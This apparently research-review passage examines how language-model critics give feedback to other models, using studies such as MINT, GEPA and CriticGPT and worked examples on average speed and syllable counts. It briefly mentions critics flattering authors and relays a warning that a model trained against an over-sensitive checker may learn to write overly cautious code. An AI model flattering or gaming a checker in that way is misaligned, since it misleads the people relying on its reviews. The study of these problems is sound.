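Zhang and colleagues compare three types of critique that differ considerably in content. GPT-4o wrote the reasoned type. They gave models already trained with reinforcement learning four attempts at each of 4,000 maths training questions, and kept the questions on which all four attempts failed. The models then revised those failed answers using each type of critique.

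| Receiver (share of questions failed) | Critique | Usable critiques | Correct revisions | Questions critiqued | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base (29.07%) | Verdict | 100% | 2.09% | 100% | 7.05% |
| | Verdict and answer | 100% | 1.98% | 100% | 6.88% |
| | Reasoned | 60.06% | 36.47% | 95.10% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (17.18%) | Verdict | 100% | 3.57% | 100% | 11.21% |
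| | Verdict and answer | 100% | 3.93% | 100% | 12.23% |
| | Reasoned | 66.08% | 44.71% | 98.25% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B (3.75%) | Verdict | 100% | 3.33% | 100% | 8.67% |
| | Verdict and answer | 100% | 3.67% | 100% | 10.67% |
| | Reasoned | 50.17% | 10.63% | 88.67% | 20.00% |

"Usable critiques" is the share of wrong answers for which the critic produced a well-formed critique. The paper calls these critiques valid, but this refers only to their form, and they can still be mistaken. The verdicts score 100% because their wording is fixed, while GPT-4o failed to write a usable critique for a third to a half of the answers.

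"Correct revisions" is the share of answers with a usable critique that the receiver then revised correctly. The last two columns count questions instead of answers. A question counts as critiqued if at least one of its four failed answers received a usable critique, and as solved if at least one of the revisions was right. Reasoned critiques could therefore reach 95% of the questions while covering only 60% of the answers.

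The "correct revisions" figure overstates the benefit of reasoned critiques because it leaves out answers without a usable critique. Counting every wrong answer, reasoned critiques led Qwen2.5-7B-Base to a correct revision in about 22% of cases (0.60 × 0.36), which is still ten times the rate for bare verdicts. Explanations helped Qwen3-8B much less, as it reasons at length before it answers and could already solve most of the questions. For that model, the same calculation gives 5.3% with reasoned critiques and 3.3% with verdicts. It had failed on only about 150 questions, and it solved 30 of them with reasoned critiques and 13 with verdicts.

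The reasoned critiques also contain more than reasons. In the printed example, a problem about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o goes through the solution in seven steps, approves the sound ones and objects to a formula in the third. It then sets out the correct approach and ends with the correct answer, 7/25. The receiver gets the location of the error, the reason it is wrong, the correct method and the answer together, so the table can't show which of them it needed.

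Judging by the middle row for each model, giving the correct answer alone hardly helped. The models got no more than 4% right, even though the researchers graded revisions by their final answer and a receiver could have passed by copying 7/25. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without an explanation gives little guidance. Alternatively, something in the revision prompt or the models' earlier training may have kept them from using an answer they couldn't derive. Rerunning the reasoned critiques without the worked solution would show how much the explanation of the error helps by itself.

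The advantage of reasoned critiques shrank when Zhang and colleagues trained the models on their revisions as well as their first answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Base then averaged 44.6% over eight benchmarks with bare verdicts, 45.3% with verdicts and answers, and 47.1% with reasoned critiques. Ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques gave 41.2%, though the new method also changes other parts of the training. If a developer only needs training material, a bare verdict, which takes no effort to write, provides a fair part of the improvement.

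### How many points, in what order and at what length

AI critics tend to make more points than human reviewers. *GoodPoint* (2026), which studies feedback on scientific papers, counted 5.7 points from human reviewers, compared with 10.8 from Gemini 3 Flash, 12.0 from Llama-3.1-8B, 20.7 from GPT-5.2 and 20.9 from Qwen3-8B. One participant found Qwen's feedback so vague that they couldn't act on it or even tell whether it was valid. Those readers were people, who tire of long lists, and a language model may handle them better. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 50 revisions by hand and found that GPT-4 had carried out 92% of the points in the critiques, their trained Llama 3 96%, and Llama 2 only 69%. The summaries in that check were only about 50 words long, so the lists of points must have been short.

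No one yet seems to have run a direct test, which would give one receiver the same faults in the same wording, first a few at a time and then all at once. Nathani and colleagues came closest when they compared revising after each critic's comments with revising once for all of them. On 100 GSM-IC problems, ChatGPT got 73 right before any revision, 73 when it revised after each critic, and 69 when it revised once for everything. It did best, with 78, when it dealt with syntax and variable names one at a time and then took the remaining comments together. This mixture didn't help GPT-3.5, which got 71 right before revision and 66 or 67 after it under every arrangement.

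A critic should put changes that other comments depend on before the rest. If one comment asks the receiver to rename a variable and another uses the old name, the second no longer makes sense once the receiver has followed the first. Similarly, a critic that recommends merging two chapters of a long report should do so before it lists faults by chapter number.

Beyond this, the order of points is a matter of judgement. Putting the most serious fault first is sensible, especially if the receiver may stop early or run out of space, but none of these researchers tested this by giving a receiver the same points with that fault first and then with it last.

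There is more evidence on length, though length rarely changes by itself. In the training runs by Zhang and colleagues, the reasoned critiques were far longer than the verdicts (683 tokens against 7 or 15, a token being a word or part of a word), but their content differed too. The researchers made a fairer comparison in another run by asking for a more detailed version of the reasoned critique. These critiques were 2,079 tokens long, and the average score was 46.0% instead of 47.1%. The researchers suggest that the longer text made it harder for the receiver to find the important information. But scores fell on four benchmarks, rose on two and stayed level on two, so a drop of about one point is weak evidence that the extra length did harm.

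*Feedback as an Interface* (2026) holds more of the content constant by giving models that revise translations the same score and main recommendation in different forms. One form is compact and omits secondary explanations, while another follows a fixed structure. The models revised differently depending on the form. The paper suggests that extra detail may lead models to make several changes at once, or that compact feedback may work because it resembles the short instructions on which developers train these models. Testing these explanations would require versions of equal length, which the paper leaves to later work.

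An apparently opposite result comes from web design. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic comments on web pages and a second model repairs them. With the paper's own critic, the average quality of the repaired pages rose from 38.5 for the shortest critiques to 54.0 for the longest. The link was weaker or inconsistent for critics trained in other ways. Nobody assigned the lengths, so the longer critiques may have gone to pages that were easier to repair, and the paper does not claim that length caused the improvement. In one of its examples, the critic pointed out that a poll page showed the results too early and that a missing post identifier kept votes from registering. The second model fixed both problems, and the page passed the two checks it had failed.

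## Saying what to do next

A critic can locate a fault and explain it without knowing how to correct it. To recommend a next step, it also has to know, or guess, what a better output would look like. A recommendation leaves the receiver with less to work out but makes it rely more on the critic being right.

### Five types of feedback

*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) divides feedback into five types, drawing on research into how people advise each other. It is a set of simulated tasks, from writing poems to moving a robot arm, in which a model acts and a program comments on the action. The model never sees its numerical reward, so it has to learn from the comments. The table applies the five types to the car problem, where the right answer is 40 km/h.

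| Type | What it contains | Comment on the answer of 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The reward or success signal, put into words | "Your answer scores 0 out of 1." |
| Hindsight positive | Why a past action was good | "You were right to use both speeds, because the car travels at each for part of the trip." |
| Hindsight negative | Why a past action was bad | "Taking the plain average was a mistake, because the car spends longer at 30 km/h." |
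| Future positive | An action that could be good next | "Divide the total distance by the total time." |
| Future negative | An action to avoid next | "Don't give the two speeds equal weight." |

The two negative comments overlap, since a receiver told that the plain average was a mistake can infer that it shouldn't take it again. A future negative comment adds more when it warns against an error the receiver hasn't made yet. "Don't weight the speeds by distance" would be a useful warning here, because the two legs are equally long and weighting by distance gives 45 again. The hindsight positive comment doesn't help the receiver find the error, but may discourage it from rewriting what was already right.

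LLF-Bench can give each type of feedback alone or mix them, so researchers can compare their effects. It also varies the wording, with about 4 to 20 templates for each type, because models can react differently to phrasings with the same meaning.

### Which way to change something

A comment can name what needs changing without giving the direction of the change. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, illustrate this with a cup of coffee. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional feedback because the person making the coffee knows to make the next cup cooler, though not by how much. If the customer says only that the temperature isn't right, the feedback is non-directional. The person making the coffee knows to change the temperature, rather than the sweetness or acidity, but not whether to make the next cup hotter or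 cooler. A rating of two out of five doesn't identify which of these qualities to change or in which direction.

Nie and colleagues compare directional feedback to a gradient, the set of slopes that an optimization program uses to improve its guesses. Each slope shows whether raising an input would raise or lower the result, and how steeply. A program with the gradient can move straight towards better values, while one with only scores must try different points and compare them.

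The Booth function, one of four standard test functions in their experiments, shows the difference:

J(x1, x2) = (x1 + 2x2 − 7)² + (2x1 + x2 − 5)²

The model is trying to minimize J, which has its lowest value, 0, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. If the model guesses 3 for both, J is 20. The slope of J is steeper for x1 (20) than for x2 (16), so a non-directional comment would be "Change x1." A directional comment would be "Lower both, and x1 a little more than x2." This is good advice for a small step, but x2 already has its best value, so the model will have to raise it again later. An accurate direction may therefore hold only for the next revision.

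GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had ten guesses per run, without seeing the formula. Nie and colleagues measured how far J was from its minimum, both at the last guess and summed over all ten. GPT-3.5 often failed to find the minimum from only its earlier guesses and their scores, while GPT-4 could improve steadily from them. Directional feedback helped both models, and their final guesses were about as good as those of an ordinary gradient program. GPT-4 still ended further from the minimum than GPT-3.5. A gradient doesn't tell a model how far to move, so each model chose its own step size, and the researchers suggest that this and the limit of ten steps explain GPT-4's worse result.

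When only scores were available, they also tried to replace the missing direction by asking the same model what change to the input would most affect the result, then passing its answer on as feedback. This worked better than scores alone but not as well as the true direction. When people ask a model to criticize its own work, they usually ask what went wrong instead. A critic that has seen several drafts and their scores could answer the question about what to change before it writes its feedback.

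Directional feedback suits qualities that the receiver can adjust directly, such as the length of an introduction or the formality of a letter. It is less useful when the method is wrong. If a critic correctly says "45 is too high", the receiver could change its answer to 44 without fixing the method.

### One line of a poem

Counting syllables gives a cleaner comparison than the car problem, because a line can only be too long, too short or right. Suppose each line must have seven syllables and the model writes:

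> The tide goes out at evening,
> The harbour lights are fading slowly

The first line has seven syllables and the second has nine. The table gives possible comments on the second line.

| Type of feedback | Comment | What the receiver can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "This line scores 0." | Something in the line is wrong |
| Hindsight positive | "The line before it is good, because it has seven syllables." | What a correct line looks like |
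| Hindsight negative, non-directional | "The number of syllables is wrong." | It must add or cut syllables |
| Hindsight negative, directional | "The line is too long." | It must cut |
| Hindsight negative, with direction and amount | "The line has nine syllables, two too many." | It must cut two |
| Future negative | "Don't add any words to this line." | It should cut or substitute, by an unknown amount |
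| Future positive | "Cut the word 'slowly'." | The exact edit |

A comment on what is wrong with a draft can give nearly as much guidance as an instruction about what to do next. If a critic says a line has two syllables too many, the receiver only has to find two to cut, and it can choose which. Telling it to cut "slowly" saves it work, but the receiver may have better information than the critic about which words matter to the poem.

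Nie and colleagues tested a complete system on poems with seven, eight, nine or ten syllables per line. One model wrote instructions, and another wrote the poem from them without seeing earlier mistakes. The system kept a new instruction only if the poems it produced scored at least as well as before, and over ten rounds its scores rose on all four tasks. They compared it with Reflexion, which has no such check and can get worse from one round to the next. Because the experiment compared whole systems, it doesn't show how much the direction in the feedback contributed.

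### Looking back and looking ahead

*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) compared agents trained with hindsight feedback, forward-looking feedback, both or neither. The agents were small models that learned to act from recorded attempts at tasks in four settings: two grid worlds, a text game about household chores and a simulated robot arm.

An expert program supplied the feedback. After each action, it compared the agent's choice with its own to write hindsight comments such as "You seem to be heading away from the right route." It then turned its own next choice into forward-looking advice such as "Turn back." The critic in this experiment therefore always had a good next action to suggest.

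Averaged over the four settings, agents without language scored 37.95% and agents with both kinds of comment scored 47.81%. Both kinds together also beat either kind alone. The exception to the general pattern was Messenger, a grid world where the agent carries a message past enemies. Agents without language did surprisingly well there, and agents with only one kind of comment needed more varied wording to beat them.

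At test time, GPT-4 wrote the feedback and could use hindsight, forward-looking advice or a mixture. Agents trained with both may have had an advantage because their training was more like the test. The experiment supports training an agent with both kinds of feedback if it will later receive both, but it is weaker evidence that every critique should contain both.

Varying the wording of the feedback helped slightly more than adding feedback had. Agents that read each message in one fixed phrasing averaged 47.81%, and the average rose to 57.95% when GPT-4 rewrote the messages in many natural ways. When Xi and colleagues gave misleading comments to agents trained on the varied messages, those agents still did about as well as agents without language. Varied wording matters here because these small agents had to learn how comments relate to actions. A large language model has already been trained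 on the same advice in many forms, so varying the wording may not help it.

Xi and colleagues also found that language feedback improved the agents' efficiency most on tasks of medium difficulty, and only a little on very easy or very hard ones.

### When advice should be much faster than a score

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some comments help more than others. In its theory, a learner takes an action, reads a comment and tries again, without seeing its reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that conflict with the comments.

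Suppose the model in the car problem is considering four ways to combine the two speeds:

- the plain average, which gives 45
- an average that weights each speed by itself, which gives 50
- the geometric mean, √(30 × 60), which gives about 42.4
- total distance over total time, which gives 40

Suppose a model has four candidate methods for calculating a car's average speed and tries the one that gives 45. The feedback "wrong" leaves three candidates, and "too high" leaves two because it also rules out the one that gives 50. "You ignored how long the car spends at each speed" leaves only distance over time, the one candidate that uses those times. A good explanation can therefore settle the next step without naming it, as long as the right method is already among the model's candidates.

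The theory assumes that the learner could tell how good any action would be if it knew the correct hypothesis, that it can judge whether a hypothesis conflicts with a comment, and that the comments are unbiased. Unbiased comments may contain noise, but on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one. A critic that keeps raising the same false alarm breaks this last assumption. If it keeps saying that the car stopped at the turning point, the learner will discard the true description of the journey and keep a false one.

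Xu and colleagues measure how informative feedback is with what they call the transfer eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action could still surprise a learner that has read the comments on all the earlier ones. The formal definition begins with a pair of hypotheses, η and η′. Assume that η′ is true, and let d be the total amount by which η fits the comments on the earlier actions worse than the best hypothesis does. A new action a is dependent on those actions, so that it holds no surprise, if for every such pair:

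d ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here r_η(a) is the reward that hypothesis η predicts for a, and ε is the error the learner can tolerate. In words, hypotheses that fit the comments about equally well must agree on how good the new action is. If they can disagree by more than ε, the action is independent and the sequence grows longer. A low dimension means each comment reveals a lot about the reward. Random text gives an infinite dimension because no number of comments would reveal anything about the reward.

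The measure reproduces Zhang and colleagues' estimate for a solution of L steps with |S| options per step, and adds the case where the critic gives the whole solution. The last column shows the effect of adding one step to the solution when each step has four options.

| Feedback | Dimension grows in proportion to | Effect of one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | Multiplies it by 4 |
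| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | Adds 4 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | Adds 1 |
| All the right steps | A constant | Adds nothing |

Learning from language can be exponentially faster than learning from rewards, and the largest speedup comes from locating the error. Adding a fix helps more when each step has many plausible alternatives. If a step has only two options, a model that knows one is wrong already knows to choose the other.

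Xu and colleagues also prove that feedback is no harder to learn from than a reward if it distinguishes every pair of hypotheses that predict different rewards. This condition isn't always necessary. If a comment reveals the best action but nothing about how good the others are, the dimension they use to measure difficulty can be infinite even though the learner solves the task at once. They therefore don't claim that the dimension sets a minimum on a task's difficulty, and they note that nobody can estimate the dimension directly for a language model.

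Their learning method, HELiX, has a model generate several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the model takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest predicted reward under any hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than asking the model for one hypothesis and one action. This suggests that a receiver can benefit from considering several readings of a comment, but the comparison doesn't test the predicted difference between types of feedback.

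### Advice meant for later tasks

When a critic writes feedback for later tasks rather than for one output, it has to choose which details to keep. "Change 45 to 40" is useful only once, while "Divide the total distance by the total time" works for any average speed. "Before you average rates, check how long each one applies" also covers an average flow of water or an average heart rate, but the receiver has to recognise that a new problem involves averaging rates.

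Reflexion, a method from 2023, uses this sort of note. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong and what to try instead, then reads the note before trying again. The note has to make sense without the failed output beside it, so the model should write "I gave both speeds equal weight although the car spent longer at 30 km/h" rather than "Fix the second sentence."

Other methods use critiques to rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before every task. ProTeGi (Pryzant et al., 2023) shows a model some examples that the current prompt got wrong, asks why the prompt might have caused the errors, and then has the model use those reasons to edit the prompt. TextGrad (Yuksekgonul et al., 2024) passes criticism backwards through a system of several model calls, so that each part gets comments on its own contribution. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) groups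 both with methods that "backpropagate" written critiques, a term taken from the procedure that traces a neural network's error back through its layers.

Researchers call these critiques textual gradients, but the analogy is loose. Nie and colleagues point out that text has no obvious equivalent of a small step, and changing one word in a prompt can have a large effect. A critique may also misidentify the cause of a failure, whereas a correctly calculated gradient gives the true slope. A system that rewrites prompts therefore needs to test each new version before keeping it.

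GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) builds such tests into its procedure. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) sets out its loop, which runs as follows:

1. GEPA selects a prompt from a pool of candidates.
2. The system attempts a small batch of tasks with that prompt.
3. A second model reads the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning and the feedback, and proposes a new prompt.
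4. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same batch. If it does better, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

In the first step, GEPA chooses a prompt based on its scores on individual tasks rather than its average score. A prompt that is mediocre overall can remain a candidate if it does best on some tasks, such as speed problems, and its lesson then remains available for later prompts. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant, describes how GEPA can also merge lessons from two prompts.

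*GEPA* (2025) reports that its method beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning with scalar rewards, by 6% on average over six tasks and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by more than 10%. These are strong results for learning from written feedback, but they don't isolate its effect. GRPO changes the model's weights, whereas GEPA changes the prompt and has its own way of selecting candidates. A fairer test would keep the rest of GEPA's procedure and replace the written feedback with scores.

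Findings from 2026 are more mixed. *Lineage Is Memory* reports that Giummarra and others found that GEPA improved accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents. They ran reasoning models on local computers, and GEPA gave those models more text to process. The paper also cites Lumer and others, who found that separate feedback on each quality carried over better than a single score when the judge was unreliable.

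SkillOpt, a newer method that *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compares with GEPA, maintains a document of advice that the receiver reads before each task. A model studies successes and failures, then proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements. This limit is a practical substitute for a step size, which text lacks. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the document beats its best previous score on separate tasks, and it keeps a list of rejected edits to make the model less likely to repeat them. Two other papers from September 2026 study the input to the model that writes the advice. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) studies which evidence to give it, and *AdaGEPA* (2026) proposes an adaptive way to allocate feedback.

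### Hints, methods and answers

A critic that knows the solution still has to decide how much of it to give away.

| Level | Comment | What is left for the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "How long does the car spend at each speed?" | Work out the times, see why they matter and choose a method |
| Method | "Divide the total distance by the total time." | Apply the method |
| Worked step | "The car covers 120 km in 3 hours." | Do one division |
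| Answer | "The answer is 40 km/h." | Nothing, for this problem |

The right level depends on what the critique is for. If the only aim is a correct revision and the critic is reliable, it has little reason to withhold the corrected step. If developers want training material, giving only the answer is a poor choice because the receiver can attach it to faulty working. If the receiver will reuse the note, the method is more useful than the answer. A hint may be enough for a strong receiver, but a weak one may calculate that the car spends two hours at one speed and one hour at the other and still not see how to use those times.

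In MINT, a benchmark of 586 problems in reasoning, programming and household tasks, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as a teacher that gives feedback after each of the receiver's turns. They prompted it not to disclose the correct solution and to "guide the assistant toward understanding how to arrive at the correct answer". The receiver has up to five turns, may run code and can propose two solutions.

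In one set of tests, the teacher had to judge the work without the solution. In another, it had the solution but was still instructed not to reveal it. Wang and colleagues also tried reducing the feedback to "good" or "bad". The table gives GPT-3.5's success rate without feedback and the change in percentage points with each kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Reasoning | Household tasks | Programming | All |
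|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 36.3% | 41.8% | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| "Good" or "bad" | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| Written, teacher without the solution | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| Written, teacher with the solution | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |

Written guidance helped the receiver more than five times as much as a verdict did. Even without feedback, the receiver could see the results of its code and learned if its first proposed solution was wrong, so these gains go beyond what that information provided.

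Access to the solution nearly doubled the benefit in programming but turned it into a loss on household tasks. A household task can be done in many ways, such as by searching the cupboards in a different order, and the solution contains only one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 became confused when it compared the receiver's approach with the one in the solution. Similarly, a critic that has one good version of an essay or a research report may treat every departure from it as a fault and recommend changes the receiver doesn't need.

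Some of the gains in reasoning and programming may also come from leaks. In one printed exchange, the guidance nearly gives away the answer even though the teacher, GPT-4, has no solution to disclose. The task is to find the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0, which is 5. GPT-3.5 proposes −5 and is told that it is wrong. GPT-4 then writes out the formula with the correct numbers in it, leaving only the arithmetic.

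### When the remedy is wrong

GPT-4, the teacher, also made two mistakes in this exchange. It first approved GPT-3.5's calculation and told it to submit its answer of −5, which used up one of the receiver's two proposals. When it later corrected the work, it attributed the error to the formula, but for a cubic equation, the formula GPT-3.5 had used is the same as the one GPT-4 recommended. GPT-3.5's actual error was entering the constant as 5 instead of −5. The correction worked because GPT-4 happened to use the right constant in its own version. A receiver that relied on the explanation would have treated a correct formula as unreliable.

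Advice can also make a receiver worse overall. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 feedback from each of seven models. GPT-4's feedback raised its success rate by 15.2 points, but feedback from a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window lowered it by 10.4 points, and feedback from Llama-2-70b-chat lowered it by 14.0. How well a model solved the problems was a poor guide to how well it taught. CodeLlama-34b-Instruct solved the fewest problems of the seven, but its feedback still raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 3.2 points. These figures reflect everything in the feedback, including mistaken approval, so they don't show how much harm wrong advice alone caused.

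A wrong remedy can do more damage than no remedy because it replaces the receiver's own search. Suppose a critic correctly says that the plain average is the faulty step and then recommends the geometric mean. A receiver that follows the recommendation will answer 42.4. If the critic had only identified the faulty step, the receiver might have found the right method. Receivers vary in how readily they follow bad advice, but a simple calculation shows what the critic should weigh.

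Let n be the receiver's chance of fixing the fault without a remedy, r its chance with a right remedy and w its chance with a wrong one. If the critic's remedy is right with probability p, adding it helps on average when:

p > (n − w) / (r − w)

Suppose the receiver revises correctly 80% of the time when the critic's remedy is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. If the receiver would fix 30% of the faults without a remedy, the critic should offer one when it is more than about 33% sure the remedy is right. If the receiver would fix 60%, the critic should be more than about 73% sure. The critic therefore needs more confidence in a remedy before offering it to a more capable receiver.

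A critic that is sure of a fault but unsure how to repair it can state the fault firmly and offer the repair as something to check: "The plain average ignores the time spent at each speed. The geometric mean might work, but check that your answer multiplied by the total time gives 120 km." The check shows that the geometric mean is wrong, since 42.4 km/h for three hours gives about 127 km. MINT doesn't compare firm remedies with tentative ones, so the benefit of this wording is a reasonable guess. It also depends on the receiver doing the check.

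## Missed errors, false alarms and flattery

A critic can be wrong about how to fix a real fault, and also about whether a fault exists. It misses an error if it approves the answer of 45 km/h, and it raises a false alarm if it objects that the answer leaves out a stop at the turning point. It may also flatter the author with a comment such as "A clear solution that shows you understand average speed." Flattery often leads to a missed error, but the cause is different, because the same critic might have reported the fault if it had thought someone else wrote the answer.

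### When false alarms outweigh the errors caught

Whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm depends on how often the receiver's first outputs are right. Let p be the share that are already right, so 1 − p are wrong. The critic catches a share r of the wrong outputs, and the receiver fixes a share f of those it is told about. The critic also raises a false alarm on a share a of the right outputs, and the receiver spoils a share b of those. This gives:

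net change in accuracy = (1 − p)·r·f − p·a·b

Here f and b are the fix and break rates calculated only over outputs the critic objected to. The formula assumes that the receiver leaves an output unchanged when the critic reports no error.

Take two invented critics and a receiver with f = 1/2 and b = 1/3. Critic A is thorough and critic B is cautious.

| | Errors caught (r) | False alarms (a) | Net change when 60% are right | Net change when 90% are right |
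|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.9 | 0.3 | +12 points | −4.5 points |
| Critic B | 0.6 | 0.05 | +11 points | +1.5 points |

Suppose the receiver writes 1,000 outputs and 900 are correct. Critic A catches 90 of the 100 errors, and the receiver fixes 45 of them. But A also objects to 270 correct outputs, and the receiver spoils 90 of those. Critic B catches only 60 errors, and the receiver fixes 30 of them, but B objects to only 45 correct outputs, and the receiver spoils 15 of those.

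A critic helps only when p is below r·f / (r·f + a·b). That limit is about 82% for A and 95% for B, and B becomes the better choice once p passes 64%. The same critic can therefore help a weak model and harm its stronger successor. A receiver that gives up right answers easily has a higher b, so false alarms do more harm.

### Errors a model recognises but does not state

A critic may miss some errors because it fails to put what it knows into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this failure in models they had trained to summarise texts, judge whether a summary had a flaw and write critiques (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022).

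To measure the gap, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. First, they took the answer that the model rated as less likely to be flawed. Second, they had the model criticise both answers, asked people how serious the valid criticisms were, and took the answer with the milder criticism. If the model's ratings pick better answers than its critiques do, the ratings must draw on something that the critiques leave out.

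The ratings picked better answers for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the ratings' advantage was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. They also offer a less interesting explanation for the result on summaries. A model might recognise the style of a writer whose work often has flaws, and so rate a summary poorly without knowing of any particular flaw in it.

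The critiques were still useful to people. Saunders and colleagues asked writers to produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, then had other people look for it. These readers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with eight critiques from the model. The writers judged about the same share of the readers' own criticisms valid in both cases (73% alone and 71% with help), so the readers seem to have discarded most of the model's bad suggestions. A model that receives the same eight critiques may be less selective.

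### Invented bugs and the length of a critique

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, commented on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train the critic.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than other contractors did, even though they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. But it also invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did. Training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, mostly by deleting some, the resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs.

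McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an invented one. They therefore built a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets developers choose the balance:

1. The critic has to begin by quoting a passage from the code, and writes four alternative comments.
2. A reward model scores the four, and the search keeps the best two.
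3. The critic extends each of these with another quoted passage and comment, again in four versions. The search repeats this until it has done four rounds and has 28 candidate critiques.
4. The search picks the critique with the highest value of: reward score + m × number of quoted passages.

A critique's total score is its reward score plus m for each passage it quotes, so a larger m favors longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five has a reward score of 0.4. If m is 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. If m is 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Developers can change m without retraining the critic.

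McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would lead to the best-trained models, and testing each one would have been too expensive. The net-accuracy formula gives part of the answer for critiques that go straight to a receiver. It implies that the bonus should shrink as the receiver's first outputs improve.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic objected, a person rechecked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the person decided the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. So the critic found faults that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its objections didn't reveal a serious problem.

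### Deciding whether a comment is worth making

By 2025, OpenAI was putting precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They want each comment to have the highest possible expected value:

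value = P·S − V − (1 − P)·F

A comment is worth making when P > (V + F) / (S + F), where P is the probability that it is correct, S is the time it saves if it is correct, V is the time needed to check it and F is the further time wasted if it is a false alarm. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the reviewer is more than about 21% sure of it. If a correction would save only 4 minutes, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should leave it out even when certain that it is correct.

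The argument about noisy tools concerns people. A model can't lose patience with its reviewer and switch it off, and it can often check a comment easily. But a false alarm may do more damage when a model follows comments without checking them, so there is still a case for precision.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when training models that generate code. It tolerates automated checks that raise too many false alarms, because catching every possible mistake matters more there. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker for both jobs, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may start to write overly cautious code.

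The trade-off between missed errors and false alarms also depends on what the critic can see. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Giving a critic better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas telling it to be stricter or more lenient mostly trades one for the other.

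When the reviewer was in use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because an author can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

### Requests for explanations and fixes

Critics in more recent experiments still reject much correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict. A longer one also asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was "no". The table gives the results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

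| Model | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, longer prompt | Missed errors, verdict only | Missed errors, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

With the longer prompt, every model missed fewer bugs but rejected more correct programs. The effect on GPT-4o was severe. If a receiver starts at 90% accuracy and has the hypothetical fix and break rates from the earlier example, GPT-4o's additional false alarms would increase the receiver's loss from 3 points to 17. A fuller critique should make real errors easier to fix, but the receiver would still lose about 12 points even if it fixed all of them.

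The longer prompt asks for the verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to influence it. The request itself seems to have made the models stricter, perhaps because it mentions further work only for programs that fail, which could suggest that a failure is expected. Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that asked for a short explanation whichever verdict the model gave. On HumanEval, this raised the false-alarm rate for three models and lowered it slightly for Gemini and Mistral, so asking for an explanation either way doesn't fully solve the problem.

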